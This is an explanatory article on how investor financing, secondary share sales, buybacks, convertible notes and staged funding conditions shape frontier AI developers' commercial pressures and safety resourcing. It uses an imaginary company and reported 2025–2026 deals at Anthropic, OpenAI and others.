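# How Investor Financing and Secondary Share Sales Shape Frontier AI Developers' Incentives

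## How AI developers raise money and who receives it

Frontier AI developers are companies that build the most capable AI models of their day. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, a laboratory inside Google's parent company, Alphabet; Meta, which owns Facebook; and xAI, which Elon Musk founded and which now belongs to his rocket company, SpaceX.

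Frontier AI developers often spend more than they take in. OpenAI took in about $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and spent roughly $2.20 for each dollar of revenue, according to figures compiled from press reports in Smalera's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026). Anthropic pays xAI $1.25 billion a month to rent about 325,000 Nvidia chips, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), an analysis of company filings. Developers cover these costs by selling new shares, borrowing, and taking investment from the same companies that sell them chips and computing. Their employees and early backers also sell shares they already hold, and the developer may receive nothing from those sales.

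Investors expect a profit. That expectation can create commercial pressure, meaning any force that makes decision-makers worse off if growth slows or a product is delayed. This pressure could reduce safety resourcing, which is the staff, computing power, money and time that a developer gives to making its models safe. But investors' money also funds safety research, so a large deal could increase or reduce safety resourcing. The effect depends on details that headlines usually leave out, such as who received the cash and who gained voting rights.

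### Shares, votes and valuations

A share is a unit of ownership that normally carries both a claim on the company's profits and a vote in choosing its directors, but a company can separate the two. Control rights are powers to vote, appoint directors or block decisions. Amazon has put $18 billion into Anthropic, by AllMind's count, and its stock there carries no vote. Meta plans a new class of nonvoting shares to pay for acquisitions and staff while its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, keeps control, according to the news report *Meta eyes record $97.5B equity raise for AI*. Investors in private companies also tend to buy preferred shares, whose owners get their money back before ordinary shareholders do if the company fails or is sold for a low price. Staff usually hold ordinary shares.

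The headline figure in a funding round is the post-money valuation, which is the price of one new share multiplied by the total number of shares. It includes the money just raised. In May 2026, investors agreed to pay $65 billion for about 6.7% of Anthropic, which implied a valuation of $965 billion. Because the newest shares often carry better terms than older ones, this figure can overstate what the whole company would sell for.

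Developers can also borrow. OpenAI has a credit line of about $4.7 billion from a group of banks, which it had not used when it announced its March round (OpenAI, 2026). Sometimes a separate entity borrows instead. Smalera describes a reported $36 billion debt deal in which such an entity buys Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic, giving lenders a claim on the chips and on Anthropic's rent.

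A convertible note is a loan that turns into shares at a later event, often the next sale of shares and often at a discount. Suppose a fund lends $80 million on a note with a 20% discount, and new investors later pay $40 a share. The fund converts at $32 and receives 2.5 million shares, worth $100 million at the new price. Amazon invested its first $8 billion in Anthropic through convertible notes between 2023 and 2025.

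Getting money out of a private company is harder than putting it in, because the shares have no open market and holders generally need the company's consent to sell. An initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of shares on a stock exchange, removes these barriers, but a lock-up usually follows, during which existing holders may not sell. Lock-ups are meant to stop insiders from dumping stock as soon as trading starts, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*. They customarily last 180 days. After its June 2026 listing, SpaceX let most holders sell in stages and locked Musk's stake for 366 days, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Weighs Shareholder Sales In Mega-IPO, Breaking From SpaceX* (2026) reported.

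### One company, three deals

An imaginary developer called Tern has 100 million shares and $0.5 billion in the bank. The founders own 50 million of the shares, the staff 30 million and early investors 20 million.

Tern first holds a primary round, which is a sale of newly created shares. Outside investors buy 25 million of them at $40 each, and Tern receives the $1 billion. There are now 125 million shares, so the post-money valuation is $5 billion and the new investors own 20%. The staff still have 30 million shares, but their stake has fallen from 30% to 24%. Tern can spend the money on chips and researchers, and the new investors bear the risk that it spends it badly.

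A year later, with the price still $40, some employees want to buy houses, so they sell 5 million of their shares to a fund for $200 million. This is a secondary sale, a sale of existing shares in which the proceeds go to the selling shareholders, so Tern receives nothing. The employees keep the $200 million whatever later happens to Tern, and the fund now bears the risk of holding those shares. When a company organises a secondary sale at a set price and gives eligible holders a set period in which to sell, the sale is called a tender offer.

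Then the staff sell another 5 million shares at $40, this time to Tern itself. In a company buyback, the company uses its own cash to buy existing shares. Tern cancels the shares it buys.

| Stage | All shares | Tern's cash | Staff's shares | Staff's cash from sales | Who took on risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100m | $0.5bn | 30m | none | |
| New shares sold | 125m | $1.5bn | 30m | none | New investors |
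| Staff sell to a fund | 125m | $1.5bn | 25m | $0.2bn | The fund |
| Tern buys staff shares | 120m | $1.3bn | 20m | $0.4bn | Everyone who did not sell |

(To keep the sums clean, Tern spends nothing else in between.)

The last row is the least intuitive. Before the buyback, the market price implied that Tern's business was worth $3.5 billion, on top of its $1.5 billion in cash. If the business turns out to be worthless, each share's part of the cash is $12 without the buyback but $10.83 with it, because Tern has spent $200 million to buy back only 5 million shares. The remaining holders are $140 million worse off in total, and the employees who sold are $140 million better off than if they had kept their shares. If the business instead doubles in value, the remaining holders are $140 million better off and the sellers $140 million worse off. So a buyback at a fair price costs the remaining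 holders nothing on the day, but it leaves them more exposed to how the business performs, with less cash behind each share. It also uses company money that could have paid for computing, salaries or safety work, which the fund's purchase did not.

OpenAI sold new shares in March 2026. Its staff had sold $6.6 billion of stock in October 2025, and the buyers in staff sales of that period were outside investors such as Thrive Capital and SoftBank. Later in 2026, OpenAI itself bought back roughly $7 billion of shares from current and former employees, according to unnamed people cited by the Indian business newspaper Mint. That is nearly 6% of the sum OpenAI had announced in March. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* describes a smaller buyback that Anthropic offered in 2025, worth several hundred million dollars in total, at the share price of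 its latest funding round.

A company and its existing shareholders can sell shares in the same offering. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, Anthropic sold 956.35 million new shares in its November 2026 listing, while existing holders sold 23.65 million, from which the company received nothing. At $83 a share, Anthropic raised about $79 billion and the holders received about $2 billion, before fees.

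### The main rounds

Some investors funded Anthropic before it had a product to sell. Its founders started the company in 2021, and the crypto exchange FTX invested that year. Google invested $300 million in 2022, according to DatacenterDynamics, and Claude did not launch until March 2023. Investors at that stage have no sales figures, so they judge a company by its founders and research plan. The company's main constraint is how many months its cash will last. After FTX collapsed, its creditors profited from the investment when its estate sold a stake of roughly 8% of Anthropic to institutions in 2024 for a reported $884 million. None of the money from this secondary sale went to Anthropic.

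Anthropic's later rounds give the best series of valuations, because the company published the amount and valuation each time. It raised $3.5 billion in March 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and another $13 billion that September (Anthropic, 2025). In 2026 it raised $30 billion in February (Anthropic, 2026) and $65 billion in May (Anthropic, 2026). Fortune (2024) covered OpenAI's earlier round. xAI is now covered only as part of its owner, which Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) grouped with OpenAI as a rival to Anthropic.

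| Date | Developer | Raised | Post-money valuation | Part of company sold | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Anthropic, before any product | $0.3bn | – | – | DatacenterDynamics |
| Oct 2024 | OpenAI | $6.6bn | $157bn | 4.2% | Fortune |
| Mar 2025 | Anthropic | $3.5bn | $61.5bn | 5.7% | Anthropic |
| Sep 2025 | Anthropic | $13bn | $183bn | 7.1% | Anthropic |
| Feb 2026 | Anthropic | $30bn | $380bn | 7.9% | Anthropic |
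| Mar 2026 | OpenAI | $122bn | $852bn | 14.3% | OpenAI |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | $65bn | $965bn | 6.7% | Anthropic |
| Jun 2026 | SpaceX, owner of xAI (stock market listing) | $75bn | $1,765bn | 4.2% | AllMind |

The percentages come from simple division, and the amounts are not fully comparable. OpenAI described its $122 billion as "committed capital". Amazon promised $50 billion of it, and $35 billion of that depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Anthropic's $65 billion includes $15 billion that large cloud companies had already promised. SpaceX's valuation covers rockets and satellites as well as AI, so it does not give a separate value for xAI. The amount SpaceX raised later rose to about $85.7 billion, when the banks running the sale used an option to buy extra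 shares.

OpenAI raised $40 billion in March 2025, in what The Stack's *Anthropic raises $30bn at $380bn valuation* called the largest private funding round up to that time.

Growth in a company's valuation also overstates the gains of people who already hold shares. Anthropic's valuation rose almost sixteenfold between March 2025 and May 2026, but $108 billion of the rise was cash from later investors. With each round's new money excluded from its valuation, existing shares rose to about 2.8 times their value at the previous round, then 1.9 times, then 2.4 times. That compounds to roughly 12.5-fold, or somewhat less if Anthropic issued more shares to staff during that time. It is still a very large gain for fourteen months, and it gives every early holder a great deal to lose.

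### Developers with a parent to pay

Google DeepMind has no share price of its own and sells no stakes. Alphabet funds it, mostly from advertising and cloud computing. Alphabet's operations generated $174 billion in cash in the year to March 2026, and it owed just over $100 billion (Alphabet, 2026). Meta funds its AI work in a similar way, and its operations generated $97 billion in cash in the first nine months of 2026 (Meta, 2026). These labs can delay a model and still make payroll because advertising revenue keeps coming in, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable second business.

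The contrast was much sharper two years ago. In June, Alphabet expected to spend $180–190 billion on data centres and other long-lived assets in 2026, about six times what it spent in 2022 and more than the cash its operations had generated over the previous year. That month it raised about $85 billion by selling new shares. In the third quarter its spending exceeded its operating cash flow by $9.1 billion, and it issued $28.7 billion of debt, as IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss, Ad Slowdown* reported. In October, Meta announced plans to sell $97.5 billion of shares, including $60 billion in a later programme whose terms are not settled. Big technology companies used to pay for such investment out of cash, as Reuters' *Meta eyes record $97.5 billion equity raise to fund AI infrastructure push* (2026) noted, and Meta had just had its first quarter of negative free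 cash flow in over a decade.

The ratio of a raise to a year's revenue is a rough measure of how much a developer depends on new investors. OpenAI's March round was about five times its annual revenue at the time ($2 billion a month). Anthropic's May round was 1.4 times its run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. The ratio is under 0.4 for Meta's whole plan and about 0.2 for Alphabet's sale. By this measure, the parent-funded labs still depend less on new investors than the others do, though they have moved closer to them.

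They also answer to shareholders. Alphabet's stock fell more than 10% in after-hours trading when it published those third-quarter results. Profit had missed forecasts and advertising had slowed, so AI spending was only one of the causes. To the extent that investors were reacting to the spending, they wanted either less of it or faster returns, and these demands would affect a lab very differently.

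### What to ask of any deal

Five questions apply to all of these developers, whether the deal is a private round, a staff sale or a listing.

1. How much growth does the deal need? An investor who paid $40 for a Tern share and hopes to triple the money needs a price of $120. With 120 million shares that makes Tern worth $14.4 billion, and more if it has to sell further shares on the way. The next thing to work out is what revenue could support such a figure, and by when.

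2. What rights come with the money? These may be votes, a board seat or a veto. They may also be a staged payment, which is promised investment that the investor pays only when a stated condition is met. An investor with no vote at all can still have a strong influence if billions depend on a milestone or a listing.

3. Who may sell, when, and at what price? Tern's staff after two sales have $400 million in hand and 20 million shares still at risk. An employee who could not take part has only the shares. The two may feel quite differently about delaying a product launch before the next sale.

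4. What will rivals do next? Alphabet announced its share sale four days after Anthropic's $65 billion round. The order of events proves little, since Alphabet explained the sale by customer demand that it could not meet, and a raise of that size takes longer than four days to prepare. A better test is whether a competitor changed its spending or its release dates afterwards.

5. How much reaches safety work? Anthropic put safety and interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model) first among the expected uses of its May money, ahead of computing capacity and products, and gave no amounts. Cash from a primary round can at least go to safety teams if managers choose to send it there. In a secondary sale there is no new cash for them to allocate, and a buyback leaves them with less.

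## Estimating the growth that a financing requires

An investor who wants to triple their money in five years needs a return of about 25% a year. If the company pays no dividends, that return has to come from a higher share price. Buyers of young companies judge them mostly by revenue, so two short steps turn the price of a deal into an amount of revenue:

*Value needed = valuation × (1 + yearly return)^years*

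*Revenue needed = value needed ÷ price-to-revenue multiple*

The price-to-revenue multiple is what buyers pay for each dollar of a company's yearly revenue. Anthropic's was about 20 in May 2026, based on its run-rate revenue.

### What a price implies

Investors in Anthropic's May round valued the company at $965 billion. For them to earn 15% a year over five years, that value has to grow 2.01-fold, to about $1.94 trillion in 2031. If buyers then pay ten times revenue, Anthropic needs revenue of $194 billion a year. It put its run rate at just over $47 billion in May, so revenue has to grow about fourfold, or 33% a year. Anthropic has been growing faster than that. Its run rate reached $81 billion by the end of October, according to BOL News, and from there 21% a year would be enough.

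On the same assumptions, OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion has to grow to $1.71 trillion, which requires $171 billion of annual revenue. OpenAI was earning about $2 billion a month when it announced the round, so its revenue had to grow sevenfold. By September its annual run rate was about $50 billion, according to the Russian-language report *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), and revenue still had to grow 3.4-fold. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value* reported that new investors put in roughly $11 billion in November. Because they bought at a higher valuation, they need annual revenue to reach $251 billion.

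| Price | Value needed after five years | Revenue needed at ten times revenue | Run rate at about that time | Growth needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2026: $965bn | $1,941bn | $194bn | $47bn | 4.1 times |
| OpenAI, March 2026: $852bn | $1,714bn | $171bn | $24bn | 7.1 times |
| OpenAI, November 2026: $1,250bn | $2,514bn | $251bn | $50bn | 5.0 times |
| xAI, as part of SpaceX: $250bn | $503bn | $50bn | $3.2bn | 16 times |
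| Safe Superintelligence: $32bn | $64bn | $6.4bn | none | – |

The prices and run rates for xAI and for Safe Superintelligence, a small laboratory with no sales, come from *Anthropic* (Rolfes, 2026), an analyst note for the data company PitchBook. The formula is of little use for Google DeepMind, because Alphabet's share price reflects the value of a much larger business.

These calculations ignore dilution. If Anthropic gave its staff new shares equal to 15% of the total over the five years, the May investors would need $223 billion of revenue instead of $194 billion.

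The answer moves much further when the return and the multiple change. For Anthropic's May price, the revenue needed in 2031 is:

| Yearly return | At 5 times revenue | At 10 times revenue | At 20 times revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $311bn | $155bn | $78bn |
| 15% | $388bn | $194bn | $97bn |
| 25% | $589bn | $294bn | $147bn |

The largest figure is more than seven times the smallest. Investors know what return they want, but nobody knows what multiple buyers will pay in 2031. In August, bankers were comparing Anthropic with the software company Palantir, which traded at 53 times its expected 2026 revenue, and with SpaceX and the internet company Cloudflare, both at 41.6 times, according to CNA's *Exclusive-Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast, sources say* (2026). But the bankers were pricing Anthropic on its forecast revenue for 2028. A $2 trillion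 valuation, which one investor thought possible, would be about ten times that forecast.

Rolfes starts from cash flow instead of revenue and gets a much higher requirement, $345–450 billion of revenue in 2030. The calculation assumes that investors want a 12% annual return, that Anthropic turns 30–35% of its revenue into free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment), and that this cash flow grows 3% a year in the long run. Under these assumptions, a dollar of yearly free cash flow is worth 1 ÷ (0.12 − 0.03), or about $11, so a buyer would pay only 3.3 to 3.9 times revenue. This low multiple explains the gap between Rolfes's answer and $194 billion. Paying ten times revenue makes sense only if buyers in 2031 still expect years of fast growth, so the $194 billion estimate moves some of the required growth past 2031.

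A company's value depends on its profit margins as well as its sales. Rolfes estimates that if Anthropic's gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service) stayed below 35%, the company would be worth $180–290 billion even with $150–200 billion of revenue in 2030. Investors who share this view have a reason to press for lower spending, including on computing for safety research.

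Two accounting choices make Anthropic and OpenAI look more alike than they are. A fast-growing company's run rate is higher than the revenue it books over the year. When Anthropic's run rate was $47 billion, Rolfes expected it to book $35–44 billion in 2026, although it had booked $33 billion by the end of September. Anthropic also counts sales through cloud partners in full, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. A dollar of Anthropic's reported revenue therefore deserves a somewhat lower valuation multiple than a dollar of OpenAI's.

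The developers' own forecasts probably put more pressure on managers than either calculation does. Anthropic projects $190–200 billion of revenue in 2028, about three years before the formula requires that much. OpenAI expects $350 billion in 2030, up from $36 billion this year, according to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026). Investors who relied on those forecasts when they bought could be disappointed even by growth fast enough to give them a 15% annual return.

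### What the company must pay regardless

No one owes the investors this growth. If Anthropic's revenue stalled, those who bought shares in May would lose money, and they would have no claim to recover the loss unless their contracts gave them some protection.

Developers sign contracts for chips and data centres years ahead and have to pay on the agreed dates, often whether or not they use them. Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public, lists $900.9 billion of long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, according to Mint. Business Today reported that more than $70 billion is due within 12 months and more than $450 billion by 2030, with the rest due by 2045. Anthropic expects to spend another $150–175 billion under agreements that set no fixed amount.

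Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion. At that pace, it would need more than 13 years to take in $900.9 billion, and payments over the next 12 months would slightly exceed its revenue for the year.

The payments then get larger. If the 12 months end in autumn 2027, about $380 billion remains for the following three and a quarter years, or roughly $117 billion a year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) gives a similar average of $103 billion a year for the five largest deals once suppliers have delivered the capacity. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent 55% of its revenue on computing and infrastructure. To pay $117 billion a year at that ratio, it would need revenue averaging about $213 billion a year between late 2027 and the end of 2030. The May price required revenue of $194 billion in 2031. On these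 assumptions, the contracts require more growth than the investors do, and sooner. If Anthropic spent 80% of its revenue on computing, it would need an average of $146 billion a year, which is still 1.8 times its October run rate.

Anthropic could leave some of the contracts more easily than others. An earlier draft of the prospectus, seen by Reuters, put the total at $518 billion. Anthropic either could not cancel about 80% of that or had to pay it regardless of use, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. But it could largely cancel its agreements with xAI, worth up to $84.5 billion, on 90 days' notice. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* cited a third total, a New York Times count of up to $807 billion, which includes deals whose cost depends on how much capacity arrives.

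A developer can drop spending plans much more easily if it hasn't signed contracts for them. National Technology News' *OpenAI cuts compute spending target to $600bn by 2030* reported that in February 2026 OpenAI told investors to expect about $600 billion of computing spending by 2030, after outlining $1.4 trillion the year before. By July its forecast had risen to $856 billion. Anyone assessing a developer's obligations should check how much of its planned spending is under contract.

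In a podcast early this year, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the danger of overestimating growth. If growth came in at five times a year instead of ten, he said, "then you go bankrupt", a remark that Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* repeated from Bloomberg. Suppose a developer with $10 billion of revenue expects $100 billion next year and commits to $60 billion of computing. If revenue reaches only $50 billion, it will not cover the computing, even though it has grown fivefold. A developer that orders too few chips, however, has to turn customers away. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) points out that late delivery has the same effect.

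### Why Anthropic reported an $80.7 billion loss

Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, but its operating loss (operating costs minus revenue) was $693 million. Most of the difference, $72.4 billion, came from the rising value of convertible notes and similar instruments.

Suppose Tern, the imaginary developer, had borrowed $80 million on a note that the lender may swap for 2 million shares. At $40 a share, those shares are worth what Tern borrowed. If new investors later pay $200 a share, the lender's right to the shares is worth $400 million. Tern must report the note at its new value under accounting rules, so it records a $320 million loss although no cash has left the company. When the lender takes the shares, the debt disappears from the accounts. Tern's other shareholders bear the cost of the note, because they now share the company with someone who paid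 $40 for shares worth $200.

So the charge grows when the company does well. Anthropic's was $1 billion in 2023, $5.4 billion in 2024 and $34.3 billion in 2025. Anthropic's whole computing bill for the first half was $8.95 billion, so Business Today cannot be right that the loss for those six months was largely due to computing power. The newsletter thezvi already counts the notes as shares because it considers their holders now almost certain to convert them, which is the sensible approach when estimating how much of the company each share represents.

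Net loss is a poor guide to OpenAI too. It lost about $39 billion in 2025, close to Anthropic's $42 billion, but it used only about $8 billion of cash. The two companies look very different on operating results and cash:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0bn | $10bn |
| Operating loss in that quarter, counting pay in shares | $0.6bn | about $13.5bn |
| Cash and securities | $131.7bn (June 2026) | over $73bn (March 2026) |
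| Cash flow | $3.9bn gained, first half of 2026 | $45bn burn expected, all of 2026 |

OpenAI's operating loss for that quarter was larger than Anthropic's total operating losses since its founding, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026).

### How long the cash lasts

Runway is the number of months until a company runs out of money. It is roughly the company's cash divided by its monthly cash burn, which is the cash it pays out each month minus the cash it earns.

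OpenAI held more than $73 billion at the end of March 2026 and had burned $3.7 billion in the first quarter, according to Columbus Post's *OpenAI Burned $3.7 Billion in First Quarter of 2026 Despite Surging Revenue*. It now expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027. It would then have about $32 billion left at the end of 2026 and run out in roughly October 2027. At the first-quarter rate, the $73 billion would have lasted about five years.

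That estimate is too pessimistic, because much of the money from the March round had not yet arrived. OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in the first quarter, but its cash still rose by about $33 billion, so about $37 billion came in. Roughly $85 billion of the $122 billion was still to come, including Amazon's conditional $35 billion. Adding the other $50 billion and the $11 billion from November moves the date the cash runs out to April 2029 if OpenAI keeps burning $40 billion a year, or to about August 2028 if it burns $85 billion in 2028, as it forecast in February. The Financial Times reported in September that OpenAI was on track to use up the March money by 2028.

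OpenAI has repeatedly revised its forecasts of its own cash burn. In early 2025 it expected to burn about $8 billion in 2026. It raised that forecast to $17 billion later that year and to $25 billion in February 2026, according to the table in The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. The forecast is now $45 billion. The forecast for 2027 rose from about $20 billion in early 2025 to $57 billion in February 2026, but has since fallen to $40 billion. Anyone who relied on the earlier forecasts for 2026 would have overestimated OpenAI's runway, and the current forecast for 2027 could be too high or too low.

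Anthropic's business took in more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026, so dividing its cash by its burn rate gives no date when the money would run out. But most of its cash came from investors. It had $20.28 billion at the end of 2025, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*, and raised $95 billion in its two 2026 rounds.

A more useful test is to assume that sales stop growing at Anthropic, the richest independent developer. At the third-quarter pace, it takes in $68 billion a year. Its costs other than computing are about $50 billion a year, including pay in shares, which uses no cash. Computing payments add $70 billion in the first year, leaving Anthropic $52 billion short and with about $80 billion in hand. In the second year, those payments rise to about $117 billion, the shortfall reaches $99 billion, and the money runs out about 22 months after the start. Excluding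 pay in shares would add a few months. The scenario is harsh because it leaves out the proceeds of the November listing and a $15 billion bank credit line, and assumes that managers cut nothing.

### Whether a large cash balance relieves the pressure

Anthropic held $132 billion in cash in June, so one could object that it can afford to wait, and for a short delay that is true. Its revenue grew by about $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters. If holding back a model kept its revenue one quarter behind that growth for a year, it would lose about $22 billion in revenue, or a sixth of its June cash. That would be expensive but would not threaten the company.

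A long pause would be harder. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least two-thirds of Anthropic's computing in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. If Anthropic stopped training new models, it would still have to pay for most of the chips. It could sell some of that capacity to customers, who currently want more than it can supply, but more of them might switch to a rival with newer models the longer it paused.

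Cash also doesn't protect people whose wealth is in the shares from a fall in the share price. Anthropic now trades at about $1.4 trillion. Less than a fifth of that is cash, even counting the money from its listing, and the rest depends on expected future profits. A 10% fall in the share price would cost holders about $140 billion, more than all the cash Anthropic had in June. Those holders include its staff and founders, who make the decisions about delay.

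OpenAI's experience shows how quickly the pressure to raise money can return after a large financing. In the spring, its $73 billion looked like enough to make a stock market listing less urgent. By the autumn, OpenAI was trying to raise $30 billion or more at a $1.4 trillion valuation, and it then scaled the round back to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. In early December it still had not closed the round and had given investors more time. Over the same months, its expected cash burn for the year rose by 80%.

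Both developers have nonetheless delayed plans while they had plenty of cash. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. OpenAI postponed its listing until 2027, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave AI safety as the reason. The cash probably made both delays easier, but neither case proves that it caused the delay. OpenAI also had a financial reason to wait, because AI shares had been falling in the weeks before Altman's announcement.

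## Reading the terms: votes, conditions and staged payments

Cash in the bank makes it easier for a developer to wait, but promised funding can have the opposite effect, because the investor may owe it only if the company reaches a revenue target, installs enough computing capacity or changes its legal structure by a set date. Announcements rarely explain these conditions in full, and the announced total may include money the investor never pays.

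### What investors can ask for

The most detailed evidence on investors' terms is more than twenty years old. Kaplan and Stromberg (2003) read the contracts for 213 investments that venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young private companies, made in 119 American companies between 1986 and 1999. The median round was $4.5 million, and the 14 firms that handed over their contracts were not a random sample. The study is therefore a better guide to how these terms work together than to how often AI developers accept them.

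| Investors' right | Effect | Share of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Liquidation preference | They get back at least what they paid before ordinary holders get anything | 98% |
| Anti-dilution protection | They get more shares if the company later sells shares more cheaply | 95% |
| Redemption | They can demand their money back, typically after five years | 79% |
| Majority of votes | They can win a shareholder vote | 53–69% |
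| Majority of board seats | They can replace the managers | 25% |
| Staged payment | They keep part of the money until the company meets a condition | 15% |

A board majority is the most direct form of control, because directors hire and dismiss the chief executive and approve the company's strategy. In 61% of the rounds neither the investors nor the founders had a majority, so outside directors accepted by both sides held the deciding votes. Voting power often depended on results. Investors had a majority of the votes in 53% of rounds if the founders met all their targets, and in 69% if the founders missed them. At one company, investors would take over the board if managers failed to recruit a chief executive within nine months.

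A veto lets an investor with few shares block particular decisions, such as a large acquisition or a later fundraising. A veto over fundraising is very powerful at a company that depends on investors' cash. Founders can also hold vetoes, which may depend on the company's performance. In one contract, the founders could block a sale of their company for three years, but only while revenue and profit reached at least 80% of the business plan.

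Information rights entitle an investor to regular accounts, budgets and forecasts, and a board observer may attend meetings without voting. An investor cannot block decisions through either, but may learn from them that a launch is slipping while there is still time to object.

The payout order matters most when a company is in trouble. Suppose the investors who paid $1 billion for 20% of Tern have the right to take that $1 billion back first. If another company buys Tern for $3 billion, a 20% share would be worth only $600 million, so they take the $1 billion. Above $5 billion, they do better by giving up that right and taking their 20%. If Tern sells for $1 billion, the staff and founders get nothing. The investors would be content with a quick sale at that price, but the staff have a reason to gamble on a risky launch because they gain only if Tern sells for more.

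Anti-dilution protection can also shrink the staff's stake if a delay lowers the share price. If Tern later sold shares at $20, the harshest version would let the investors who had paid $40 swap each share for two. Their 25 million shares would become 50 million, and the staff's stake would fall from 24% to 20% before the new buyers received any shares. Most of the contracts that Kaplan and Stromberg read used a milder formula, but it too shifted ownership from staff to earlier investors when a company sold new shares at a lower price, whatever the reason for the drop.

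Most of these rights end at a stock market listing. In 95% of the rounds, investors' preferred shares turned into ordinary shares at a listing that met certain minimum terms, and the median contract required a share price three times what the investors had paid. A founder who wanted to end the investors' special powers within four years therefore had to raise the share price by 31% a year.

An investor without votes can still decline to invest again, sell its shares where the company allows it, or sue over a broken contract. If it has promised money on conditions, it can also be strict about whether they have been met, or waive them.

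### Why investors pay in stages

Suppose an investor is willing to put $1 billion into Tern, which has an even chance of building a model that sells. If it does, the investor's stake will be worth $3 billion. If it doesn't, Tern will have spent the money and the stake will be worth nothing. Paying everything at once gives an expected profit of $500 million, because the stake's expected value is $1.5 billion and the investor pays $1 billion for it. If the investor instead pays $400 million at the start and the other $600 million only once the model sells, the expected profit rises to $800 million, because the investor never pays the $600 million if Tern fails.

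The extra $300 million comes from the option to stop. The burden of that option falls on Tern, whose managers must now get the model to sell before $400 million runs out.

The option to stop funding a company is worth most when outsiders find it hard to tell how the company is doing. Gompers (1995), in *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, examined a random sample of 794 venture-backed companies. Investors checked on companies more often in industries with fewer physical assets, more research spending and higher market values relative to book value. They gathered information between payments and kept the right to stop funding companies that had little prospect of going public. A young AI laboratory fits this description well because its main assets are its researchers and their knowledge, which a lender could not seize.

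Investors can spread out their funding in two ways. They can invest over separate rounds, each with a newly negotiated price, as Anthropic's investors mostly have. Or they can agree on one price and pay in stages. Kaplan and Stromberg found staged payments of this second kind in about 15% of all rounds and 20% of first rounds. In two cases the investors paid only 5% at the start. Investors released the rest when, for example, the company reached a revenue figure, finished a clinical test, won a patent or hired a new executive. About 55% of the conditions in the sample had a time limit, usually 12 to 18 months. A companion study, Kaplan and Stromberg (2002), found that riskier ventures gave their investors more control and attached more conditions to the founders' rewards.

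Kaplan and Stromberg describe a weakness of such contracts that economists have long known. If a manager has several jobs and the contract rewards only one, the manager will neglect the others. A revenue target rewards a developer for sales but not for a safety test that delays them. Kaplan and Stromberg also found that contracts in research-heavy industries relied less on explicit targets and more on founders staying with the company. They suggest this may be because targets measure performance badly in those industries.

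Conditions can also reward care. Some investors in the sample released money when a company completed clinical tests, and some employees received their shares only when the US drug regulator approved a product. An investor in an AI developer could similarly hold back money until outside evaluators had tested a model. No condition that Google, Amazon or SoftBank is known to have set for OpenAI or Anthropic works this way.

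### SoftBank's $20 billion condition

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in early 2025 the nonprofit still controlled the company that took investors' money. The arrangement capped investors' profits and gave the nonprofit whatever the business earned above the cap.

On 31 March 2025, the Japanese technology investor SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion investment in OpenAI. Under the terms in SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), OpenAI would receive $10 billion in April. In December it would receive up to $30 billion more if it had completed "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall", which means changing who receives its profits and in what order. If it had not done so by the end of 2025, or in some circumstances by early 2026, the December payment would fall to $10 billion.

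So $20 billion, half of the investment, depended on the condition. That amount would have covered OpenAI's cash burn for two and a half years at its 2025 rate.

OpenAI might have hoped to replace the money elsewhere, since SoftBank's price was based on a valuation of $260 billion before the new cash, and by September sales of existing shares valued OpenAI at $500 billion. But Weber and Renbarger (2025), in *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap*, pointed out that much of this value depended on the conversion, which they called a real threat to OpenAI. If the restructuring had failed, OpenAI would have lost the $20 billion and would probably have had to seek a replacement at a lower valuation.

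In late October, SoftBank's board approved the last $22.5 billion of its own share on the condition that OpenAI completed the restructuring, according to Reuters (2025), citing The Information. OpenAI did so that month, and the nonprofit kept some powers over the new company. SoftBank paid on 26 December. SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025) put its total under the deal at $30 billion and its stake at about 11%. Other investors had added $11 billion.

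There is a reasonable case for what OpenAI did. Training leading models takes a great deal of computing, and few investors will pay for it if a cap limits their gains. The change also opened the way to a stock market listing. When the last payment arrived, Sam Altman said that SoftBank's leadership and scale "help us move faster".

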